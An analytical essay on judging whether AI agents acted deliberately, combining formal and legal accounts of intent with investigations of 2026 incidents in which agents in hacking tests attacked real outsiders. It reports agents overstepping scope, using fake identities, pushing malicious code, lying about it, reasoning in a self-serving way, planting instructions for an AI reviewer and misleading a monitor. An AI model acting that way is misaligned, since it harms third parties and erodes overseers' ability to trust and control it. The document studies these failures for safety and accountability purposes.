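Purpose is the hardest component to define, and computer scientists have tried to do so exactly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it wouldn't have acted if the act didn't affect that outcome. They assume that the agent picks the act with the highest expected value for it.

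Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this. Roughly, an agent that did *a* intended outcome O if some other act *a′* would have been at least as good for it had O been guaranteed anyway:

E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with O fixed as a would have left it]

U is the value of the result to the agent, and E is the expected value. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

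The same test works on the invoices. Say that freeing the disk is worth 10 to the assistant, running the script costs it 1, and the loss of the firm's only copies costs it 2. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Value of running the script | Value of leaving the files alone |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 | 0 |
| Disk space guaranteed | 7 | 10 |
| Loss of the invoices guaranteed | 7 | −2 |

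If the disk space were going to be freed anyway, the assistant would do better to leave the files alone, so it intended to free the disk. It didn't intend the loss, because it would still run the script even if the loss were going to happen anyway.

Now suppose that the assistant had entered a wrong total weeks earlier and that an auditor would find the error in the invoices. The value of 10 now comes from keeping the error hidden, not from freeing disk space. Running the script is again worth 7. If the firm were going to destroy the invoices that night anyway, leaving them alone would be worth 10 − 2 = 8, which is more than running the script. This time the assistant intended the loss as a means of hiding its error, even though it would rather have avoided the loss.

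Whether an outcome counts as intended depends on how the investigator describes the outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where hitting a man will stop it. Whoever diverts the trolley intended the man's death if "the trolley hits him" and "he dies" are a single outcome, but only the hit if they are separate. They suggest treating the two as one outcome if the person can't imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

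In the disk-space case, the assistant intended to remove the files from the server but not to destroy the only copies. An investigator who describes both as "deleted the invoices" will wrongly conclude that it intended both. The transcript may show whether the assistant distinguished between them, for example by considering whether to move the files to an archive.

An agent can also have several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who plants a bomb because he wants two people dead. He would plant it even if one of them were certain to die anyway, so a simple version of the test implies that he intended neither death. Both papers therefore use the smallest set of outcomes that would remove the agent's reason to act if all of them were guaranteed. If an investigator removes one possible motive and the behavior doesn't change, that motive still can't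 be ruled out, because the assistant may have wanted both the disk space and the cover-up.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require an intended outcome to be the best one the agent considered possible. Ward and colleagues reject this requirement, using the example of a video app that gains value whenever the user keeps watching, and gains most if the user falls asleep with a video running. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the app intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep, though it can't put anyone to sleep. Ward and colleagues instead limit intended outcomes to those the agent believes it can affect.

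### From values to behaviour

Nobody knows how much an AI assistant values disk space, so Ward and colleagues add a version of the definition that needs only behaviour. A tester changes the agent's surroundings so that the outcome is guaranteed, then checks whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always does what is best for it, however its surroundings change, and that departs from its usual behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real models meet these conditions approximately at best.

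In one demonstration, GPT-4, a 2023 model, was told to make the user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana" but kept hinting if the user had said "apple". By this test, it intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

In another demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the researchers added that the user already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two better explanations. The added sentence may have made it clear to GPT-4 what the text was, or it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

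The invoice case has the same problem. Telling the assistant that the firm will destroy the invoices tonight anyway also tells it that the files are invoices. If it then leaves them alone, it may have lost its motive for deleting them, or it may have learned what they were. Investigators can avoid this by identifying the files as invoices in both versions and changing only whether the firm will destroy them.

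### The law's grades of fault

The counterfactual test separates aims from side effects, but the law also punishes people for some side effects. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) uses the Law Commission's example of a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows they almost certainly will if the bomb explodes. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and in England it can meet the intent requirement for murder.

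Ashton counts a side effect as obliquely intended if the agent thought its probability was above some high threshold, either overall or assuming the agent's plan worked. The second condition covers plans that are unlikely to work, such as planting a bomb with a 1.5% chance of going off. It would also cover the loss of the only copies if the script had only a 30% chance of running but was almost certain to destroy them if it ran. This definition doesn't require knowing what the agent wanted, so oblique intent should often be easier to establish than purpose.

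The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many US states have partly adopted, has four grades of fault:

| Grade | What the person's state of mind must be | Invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is their conscious object to cause the result | The assistant deleted the invoices to hide its error |
| Knowledge | They are aware that the result is practically certain | It deleted them to free space, having established that no other copy existed |
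| Recklessness | They consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk | It noted that there might be no backup and went ahead without checking |
| Negligence | They should have been aware of such a risk | It took the invoices for duplicates without comparing the files |

English law divides things differently. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026) lists intention, recklessness and negligence.

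Purpose in the law corresponds to the purpose component, while knowledge and recklessness correspond to different strengths of foresight. The reality component resembles the Code's rule that people know a fact if they are aware of a high probability of it, unless they actually believe it to be false. By analogy, uncertainty doesn't excuse an agent that wrote "this is probably the live server" before deleting anything.

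A mistaken belief can make an agent look more culpable or less. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, points out that English law judges attempted crimes on the facts as the accused believed them to be, so a person can be guilty of attempting the impossible. An agent that attacks a test copy believing it is live would, if it were human, look worse than one that attacks a live system believing it is a test. It therefore matters what Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 believed its target was in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

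Permission and concealment don't correspond to any grade. Under the Code, a person can usually be guilty of a crime without knowing that their conduct is illegal. Concealment is mostly evidence for other components, since an agent that hides a deletion probably represented it as something the firm would object to.

Negligence is the odd one out because it depends on what the agent should have believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings, and suggest judging him by the probabilities he would have held if he had read them. Their degree of blame for an act, compared with a better one, is

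[Pr(harm | act) − Pr(harm | better act)] × (N − extra cost of better act) / N

The assessor chooses N, and the larger it is, the less the cost of acting differently reduces the blame. Suppose a reasonable check would have shown a 60% chance that deleting the invoices destroyed the only copies, and asking a partner first would have cut the chance of losing them to 1%. If asking has a cost of 1 and N is 20, the degree of blame is 0.59 × 0.95, or about 0.56. Someone still has to decide what counts as a reasonable check for an AI assistant. People are fairly good at judging what other people should know, but Ashton doubts that this skill carries over to algorithms.

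All of this applies to a model only by analogy. The Code applies to people and, where relevant, corporations, and it defines an act as "a bodily movement". Its definitions of purpose and recklessness both use the word "conscious". The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) notes that AI systems have no legal personality and that this contributes to many of the legal problems they raise. An investigator can therefore report that the assistant's conduct resembled recklessness, but not that the assistant was reckless in law.

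Legislators have nevertheless started to use the analogy. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, a 2025 bill, covers certain very large harms from a model whose conduct would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence "if committed by a human". IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes a different wording that covers cyberattacks and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Under either version, someone may have to decide what state of mind a human would have had in the model's place. The components at least divide that decision into questions that evidence can help answer.

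### Does a model have intentions at all?

On one view, saying that the assistant intended to delete the invoices is a way of describing and predicting its behaviour, and there is no further fact to find. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) takes a similar approach. It proposes scoring AI systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment (sticking to a plan over time) and coherence, then averaging the scores. Chiappetta and Mahari intend the average as a guide to how much oversight a system needs, and say that nobody has validated it yet.

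The average would be a poor guide to whether a particular act was deliberate. A system that scored 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else would average 3.2, which falls in the second-highest of the five levels. But it couldn't have destroyed the invoices deliberately without foreseeing the loss. If the behavioural view is right, investigators can fully answer the question of the assistant's intention by reporting how often it deletes the invoices and which changes stop it.

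Others look for intention in the model's internal workings. Ashton argues that algorithms "can be peered into", unlike people, and quotes an English judge who told jurors that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" and look at his intent. Intention is easiest to find in a program that explicitly predicts the results of its actions, which Ashton concedes some programs never do. Any such predictions in a language model would be spread across billions of numbers, and the Law Commission notes that even developers find it hard to say why a model produced a given output.

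If this view is right, behaviour is only indirect evidence of intention, and investigators without access to the weights will have to leave more questions open. They can still report the behaviour and what it makes more likely. Even access to the weights might not settle whether an act was deliberate. A researcher who finds an internal signal that usually appears when the model is about to destroy irreplaceable files would still have to check how often it appears when the model mistakes such files for duplicates.

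Sceptics reject the use of intentional language for models. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) distinguishes mental states that are about something in their own right from "derived" meaning, which outsiders attribute to a system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models have the intentionality people ascribe to them. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone, and point out that the performance doesn't predict what he will do off stage.

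This is a good reason not to infer a lasting character from one incident. It matters less for explaining the incident, since the invoices were deleted whether or not the assistant was playing a part. Even if the sceptics are right, the investigator can keep most of the findings by restating them without the claim that there was somebody who knew. For example, "It knew these were the only copies" becomes "its reasoning trace included a statement that no other copy existed, and it deletes the files less often when the trace includes a statement that another copy exists".

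In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, Salvaggio (2026) makes a more political objection. He argues that AI companies explain their products' behaviour only by the products' supposed intentions, which moves accountability from the design of the machine to the machine. He accepts that asking what a model is trying to do can be useful, and he criticises people who treat any such talk as a sign of having been duped, but he wants people also to ask what the designers were trying to make the system do. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) goes further and argues that current systems have no meaningful agency, so treating them as agents diverts attention from the organisations responsible.

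Salvaggio's complaint has some force in the Hugging Face case, because the investigation covered the agents' motives but not their training. But a description can suit a company and still be accurate, and findings about intent can also count against the makers. Ashton suggests that a clear definition of intent would make it harder for an algorithm's owner to plead ignorance of what it intended. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) argues for holding manufacturers to a higher standard when their agents cause harm intentionally than when the harm is accidental. How much the phrase "rogue agent" affects a company's liability is a separate, legal question.

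Investigators can ask Salvaggio's question as well as the one about the agent. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' idea of intention to a system's design. The test is whether the system was built that way in order to cause a certain outcome. OpenAI called the main model in the Hugging Face incident "highly persistent". Training plans and internal messages could show whether OpenAI chose the training to produce that persistence or whether it was a side effect.

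## Testing whether the model acted deliberately

Investigators can test the components of deliberate action in five ways. They can read the reasoning trace, replay the incident with one fact changed, question the model separately, put other models in the same situation, or examine activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text). In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, between them used all five on a group of similar incidents. In each one, an AI agent in a hacking exercise attacked someone outside the exercise. The agents usually wrote that the target was simulated, or at least part of the exercise, and the investigators had to decide how far to trust those statements.

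### The incident at the AI Security Institute

In late July 2026, UK AISI was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated networks and retrieve a flag. Its *Incident Report* explains that it ran such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system on July 28 and then reviewed 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

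XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. After trying the permitted methods and failing, Mythos 5 concluded that the target network got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and looked for related projects. It chose one maintained by a real developer with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 opened an account, submitted a change containing malicious code, and pressed the maintainer to accept it. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called it an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it, and tried to put the malicious code back. The maintainer never accepted the change, and the run ended when Mythos 5 used up its token limit.

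The fake accounts are strong evidence of concealment, and Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic calling it "a severe form of dishonesty". But an agent that thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise would probably also have deceived them, since tricking people is a normal part of a simulated attack. The fake accounts therefore have a likelihood ratio near 1 on whether Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was real. In August, AISI's researchers were still unsure "to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

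Some less dramatic runs provide better evidence about permission. In these runs, AISI's instructions mistakenly put the network the agents needed off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. It may have correctly guessed that the restriction was an error, but it could not have misunderstood the restriction by mistaking a real network for a simulated one.

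### Anthropic's four incidents

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four incidents from the company's testing. Anthropic had found three of them in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth turned up in August, in a batch of transcripts that search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Finding the known incidents again is a sensible but limited check, because a scan with only a 50% chance of catching each incident would still have a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four.

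| Model | What it did | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library, and used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into an outside system, then stopped when it recognised a real company | Part of a sealed replica of the internet, until the end |
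| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried repeatedly to abandon an impossible task, then broke into an outside system | Part of the exercise |

An outside partner had built all the exercises. The prompts told the agents they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures because the agents seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

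It still treats the configuration error as the immediate cause, but it also faults the models for biased reasoning (reading evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and recklessness (being willing to keep pursuing a task when this could do harm). Anthropic found no sign that the agents had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to hide their actions from their operators.

### How far to trust the reasoning trace

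The reasoning trace is the natural place to start, because it may contain a direct statement about any of the five components. But the model may have left out its real reasons, or written down reasons that had little to do with what it did.

An agent's statement about its target is better evidence of what it believed when the statement doesn't excuse its actions. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real website with real users. An agent looking for an excuse would be unlikely to write that, so it is good evidence that Opus 4.7 believed the target was real. "This is a simulation" makes the attack look harmless, so an agent might write it whether or not it was treating the target as simulated.

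Anthropic compared how Mythos 5 interpreted the same evidence during the PyPI attack and outside it. Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the attack, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled about 1% of them as real. It had described 72% as part of a simulation and hadn't addressed the question for the other 27%.

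So the model could recognise the evidence, but something about its situation stopped it from doing so in writing. The cause may have been a wish to continue, or it may have been the background it was given. The exercise did begin in a simulated environment, and the prompt said there was no internet access, so an honest reader with that background would also have called fewer of the outputs real. But background alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 79% to 1%.

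When a model's written reasoning doesn't mention harm, that is harder to interpret than when it does. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's own follow-up study, replayed the AISI incident and found explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model. In the other runs, the model may not have considered harm, or may have considered it without writing it down. Anthropic accepts that models don't always write down everything they are thinking, and cites evaluations in Mythos 5's system card and 2026 work by Betley and colleagues as evidence.

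A misleading reasoning trace can also mislead the people or models that read it. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, a language model, on the PyPI transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, apparently because the talk of a simulation led it to treat them as harmless. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Human investigators could guard against the same error by classifying the actions before reading the reasoning.

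Investigators also need to know whether they are reading the full trace or a summary written by another model, because some companies supply only the summary. When Järviniemi and colleagues ran their replays with summaries, between 15% and 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained what looked like a refusal to continue, as did the original incident transcript. The researchers think the summarising model was refusing to summarise. An investigator who didn't know this could report that the agent had recognised its conduct as wrong, refused, and gone ahead anyway.

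### Replaying the incident with one fact changed

A replay tests whether a belief or aim affected what the agent did, so it can provide evidence about purpose, reality and permission. It depends less on the agent's honesty than the trace does.

Long-running agents produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the older text with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues used this feature to summarize the worst run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They removed words such as "persona" that wrongly described the maintainer as simulated. They then prepared 16 further edits that made it clearer that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. One edit added that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, and another that the attack would have consequences for real people.

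The experiment ran each model 25 times in each of nine conditions, with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 of the edits. Each run could last up to 50 turns. Another AI system simulated the responses to the agent's commands, so nothing reached the internet.

Mythos 5 continued the attack regardless of how many edits the summary contained. With all 16 edits, it continued in 25 of 25 runs, which suggests a true rate of at least 89%. A run counted as continuing the attack if the agent harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to. The researchers then added a section telling the agent that the maintainer was real and out of scope, and not to attack. The agent still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

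The obvious explanation is that Mythos 5 didn't care whether the maintainer was real. Another possibility is that it was simply carrying on with its existing plan. One of the 16 edits included a statement that nothing in the exercise used the maintainer's software, so the attack wouldn't reach the flag. This should have stopped Mythos 5 if it was accepting harm to a stranger in order to get the flag, but it continued with the attack, which was still on the summary's ranked list of next steps.

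Anthropic found direct evidence of such momentum in the PyPI incident. It replayed the run from points near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own work came after the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did.

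This may also explain an apparent conflict between the two sets of replays. When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet and wasn't a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. AISI's 16 edits didn't stop it at all. But Anthropic put its line in the latest output, before the agent had committed to the plan, while AISI spread its edits through a long summary of an attack already under way.

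The replays of Opus 4.7 separate reality from permission more cleanly:

| What Anthropic added to the Opus 4.7 transcript | Replays in which it went on to access the real company's systems |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access wasn't permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

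Most of the 23% involved only reading pages or data. Evidence about permission had a large effect, but more evidence that the company was real had none, as one would expect if the model already believed it was real. The best reading is that Opus 4.7 knowingly attacked a real company and assumed it was allowed to. It questioned this assumption, by raising ownership or authorisation, in only 1.5% of replays.

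The internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, which suggests that it took the other targets to be simulated. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of runs. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and it always stopped when Anthropic started its reasoning with a sentence saying that the environment was real.

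So statements about the model's situation affected what it did, at least when somebody else wrote them. Replays estimate how often a model would act in some way, but the original run may have been an exception, as the 5.5% illustrates.

Another set of replays helps explain why the research model started looking for other targets after its assigned one shut down. Anthropic gave it a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and the model then gave up within four turns of losing its target in every replay. By the counterfactual test, it wasn't attacking the neighbouring systems for their own sake, since it gave up once it had another acceptable way to finish.

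Each of these replays changes more than one thing. An extra line about the real internet also draws attention to the question, and a new prohibition may suggest that somebody is watching. Investigators can partly control for this by making a dummy edit of the same length in the same place. Anthropic did something similar when it started the research model's reasoning with a neutral sentence, and the model then stopped in 14% of replays. The invented responses are another weakness, because an agent that notices them has good reason to think it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 9% of AISI's replays.

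### Questioning the model separately

Investigators can also pause a transcript, ask the model a question, and discard the answer so that it doesn't affect the run. This tests whether the model could have foreseen the harm or recognised that the target was real. It can't show that the model was considering either of these before somebody asked.

Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 direct questions, starting from the same edited summaries. After about four edits, it said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. It would still carry out the attack when told to get on with the task. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also fairly often condemned the attack when asked but carried it out when told to continue. Of the seven models compared, only Opus 5.5 never attacked.

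The gap between what a model says and what it does depends on the question. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. The researchers suggest that alignment training, which teaches a model to behave well, may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they had too little information about the training to test this. If they are right, a model's good answer about right and wrong would not show what was guiding it two hundred steps into an attack.

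Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points in the PyPI transcript whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after committing to the plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and later to nearly zero, where it stayed while the agent published the package. It then jumped to about 40% after the software summarised the transcript for the second time. As the attack went on in the AISI replays, Mythos 5 also said more often that the maintainer was simulated.

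New evidence could have justified Mythos 5's growing confidence that the maintainer was connected to the exercise. To check this in the AISI replays, Järviniemi and colleagues gave Opus 5 the tool outputs without Mythos 5's reasoning and asked it, in effect, for a likelihood ratio on whether there was a connection. Opus 5 found that the outputs favoured no connection in 18 of 25 runs, were neutral in six, and favoured a connection in one. Mythos 5 therefore grew more confident of a connection while the evidence mostly pointed against it.

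The setting of a question affects the answer as much as its wording does. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read. When it gave a chance of real harm, such as 10%, and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. Anthropic points out that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report.

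Confessions need the same caution. In 75% of answers, Opus 4.7 said it had authorisation. Anthropic then asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, and told the model to consider what it should do if it couldn't identify such a grant. After that, the model conceded in every answer that it had no permission. A model would concede this if it had known all along, if it hadn't thought about it until then, or if it tends to agree with pointed questions. The concession is good evidence that the model could have worked out the answer by asking itself, which is closer to negligence than to knowledge.

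### Examining activations

Activations might show that a model represented something it never wrote down, which would mainly help in judging foresight and reality. Anthropic used two tools to study activations. A natural language autoencoder describes activations in a paragraph of text. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a particular word.

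During the PyPI attack, Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, though nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. The T-lens detected words of doubt such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences.

The T-lens figures give a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 per position for whatever distinguishes the two kinds of sentence, and neighbouring positions are far from independent. We can't yet calculate a likelihood ratio from the 19% because we don't know how often the autoencoder produces "real" descriptions when a model has every reason to think its environment is simulated. Such tools can also produce false descriptions. Mythos 5 plainly registered in some form that the outputs looked real, and the tools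 could have detected that even if the model hadn't concluded that the outputs were real.

Anthropic calls the evidence weak and recognises a similar problem with descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". The model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and it was going to continue, so the description may accurately describe the text without revealing a hidden motive. Anthropic also reports no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning.

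### "This is probably a simulation": belief or excuse?

Suppose an agent attacks a real maintainer, and its reasoning trace includes the sentence "this is probably a simulation". The proposition to test is that the agent believed the maintainer was simulated, and the alternative is that it believed the maintainer was real. Neither should mention an excuse, just as the invoice propositions could not mention the cover-up.

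The value of the sentence then depends on how the agent's traces come about. With invented figures:

| How the trace comes about | Chance of the sentence if the agent took the maintainer to be simulated | Chance if it took the maintainer to be real | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes what it takes to be true | 90% | 5% | 18 |
| The agent writes whatever allows the task to continue | 90% | 85% | 1.06 |

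Even a modest chance that the trace is self-serving removes most of its value as evidence. An investigator who thinks both readings are equally likely, whichever proposition is true, should average the chances before dividing. The second column of figures averages 45%, so the LR is 0.90 / 0.45 = 2. If the odds start even, the sentence raises the probability of a sincere belief to 67%, compared with 95% for an investigator who trusts the trace.

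There is good reason to lean toward the second row for Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which appeared as an argument in 90% of Mythos 5's answers. Many human programmers keep such a file, so its LR is about 1. Other arguments were circular. For example, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise must have a solution and that attacking the maintainer was the only way left, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise.

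All of these bad arguments supported continuing the attack. If the model had just been careless, some of its mistakes should have favored stopping. Mythos 5 also made more such mistakes than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

The one-sidedness could have a more innocent explanation. Developers train models largely in simulated environments, and Anthropic suggests that its models may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. A model with that habit would mistake real environments for simulated ones more often than the reverse, even without a motive. But the habit alone wouldn't explain why Mythos 5 admitted possible harm twice as often in private, or why it kept attacking after writing that the maintainer was real.

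In the most informative replay so far, Anthropic made the real internet harder to ignore just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Those actions should have become much rarer if the model had been acting only because it took the target to be simulated. If all the earlier actions came from the 89% of replays in which it expressed no such doubt, the rate in that group was about 51%. Only 12% of replays were in that group after the change, so the overall rate should have fallen to about 6%.

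Each new replay that includes such an action has an LR of 0.45 / 0.06 = 7.5 in favour of the view that the stated belief made no difference, and each replay without one has an LR of 0.55 / 0.94, or about 0.59. Nine actions in twenty replays would give a combined LR of about 200,000. That is overwhelming evidence against the simplest version of the sincere account, in which any doubt about the simulation would have stopped the agent. It is weaker evidence that Mythos 5 believed the target was real, because an agent can write "this might be real" and still think it very unlikely.

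The unambiguous line did stop the original plan, but that doesn't settle the question either. An agent that sincerely believed something false would stop on learning the truth, and one that was relying on an excuse might also stop because it no longer had the excuse.

Two further replays would help. In one, investigators would keep the evidence about the maintainer the same but give the agent a permitted route to the flag. An agent that had weighed the evidence honestly should say the maintainer was simulated as often as before. Suppose it said so in 90 of 100 replays when the attack was its only route, and in 30 of 100 when it had another. About two thirds of the 90 statements would then have depended on the agent needing that conclusion. This would show that the task was distorting the agent's reasoning, but not whether the agent believed what it said.

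To test whether the agent believed the maintainer was real, investigators could give it a choice that only makes sense if it did, and in which an excuse would not help it. For instance, the agent could send a message immediately, at 3 a.m. the maintainer's time, or just as easily schedule it for 9 a.m. An agent that believed the maintainer was an automated character would have little reason to wait. The investigators would first run two control groups in which the agent had full permission, telling one group that the maintainer was a program and the other that the maintainer was a real volunteer. If 10% of the first group and 80% of the second waited for morning, then waiting would have a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of the agent having believed the maintainer was real.

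An agent that waits may just be hedging. In five places, Mythos 5 reasoned that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, though it never did so when it was about to do something harmful. But an agent that hedges has noticed that the target might be real, and a person who noticed this and carried on could be reckless under the Model Penal Code. For many purposes, investigators may therefore not need to decide whether the agent weakly believed the environment was simulated or was using that idea as an excuse.

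### Other models in the same situation

Putting other models in the same situation tests how much of the conduct was due to the situation. It reveals little about what the original agent believed, but it can show what a comparable model would have noticed, which is one way to set a standard for negligence. When Järviniemi and colleagues told models to investigate whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models concluded in most runs that the maintainer was real. The evidence was apparently good enough for a careful model to reach that conclusion, though the researchers caution that the right answer is less clear because their own setting was simulated.

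Both organisations also built new simulated exercises. AISI used 100 scenarios and counted how often an agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic used exercises that could be solved only by going out of scope, and counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity or deceiving someone.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
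|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Anthropic's rates are higher partly because it counted more kinds of action and because the AI system running its exercises tried to provoke misconduct. Mythos 5 has by far the highest rate in both sets. AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra (32%), GPT-5.6 Sol (7%), GPT-5.5 (0%) and Opus 5.5 (0%). Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated.

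A low attack rate can reflect practical obstacles rather than restraint. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, the main reason in their traces was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. The other models mainly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's 0% rate might therefore rise if attacking became easier. Training can evidently also make a large difference in the same situation. In Anthropic's simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident, none of its production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to cheat on tests did so in 38% of runs.

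### Where AISI and Anthropic agree and differ

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day in October as AISI's account, reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. That fits AISI's count of ten runs across all models, since Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes the remaining two actions to a single run. Anthropic also examined the eight less serious runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of them, and in five it tried to plant instructions for an AI system that it expected to review its code.

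Anthropic and AISI agree on what Mythos 5 did. They also agree that it was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behave this way much less. Both conclude that Mythos 5's reasoning favoured whatever let it finish the task, although Anthropic argued this most fully for the PyPI incident. The teams shared and discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

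Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' better behaviour, but AISI says it can't rule out that they behave well because they are better at recognising a test of their alignment. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its traces, while the more recent Anthropic models raised it much more often.

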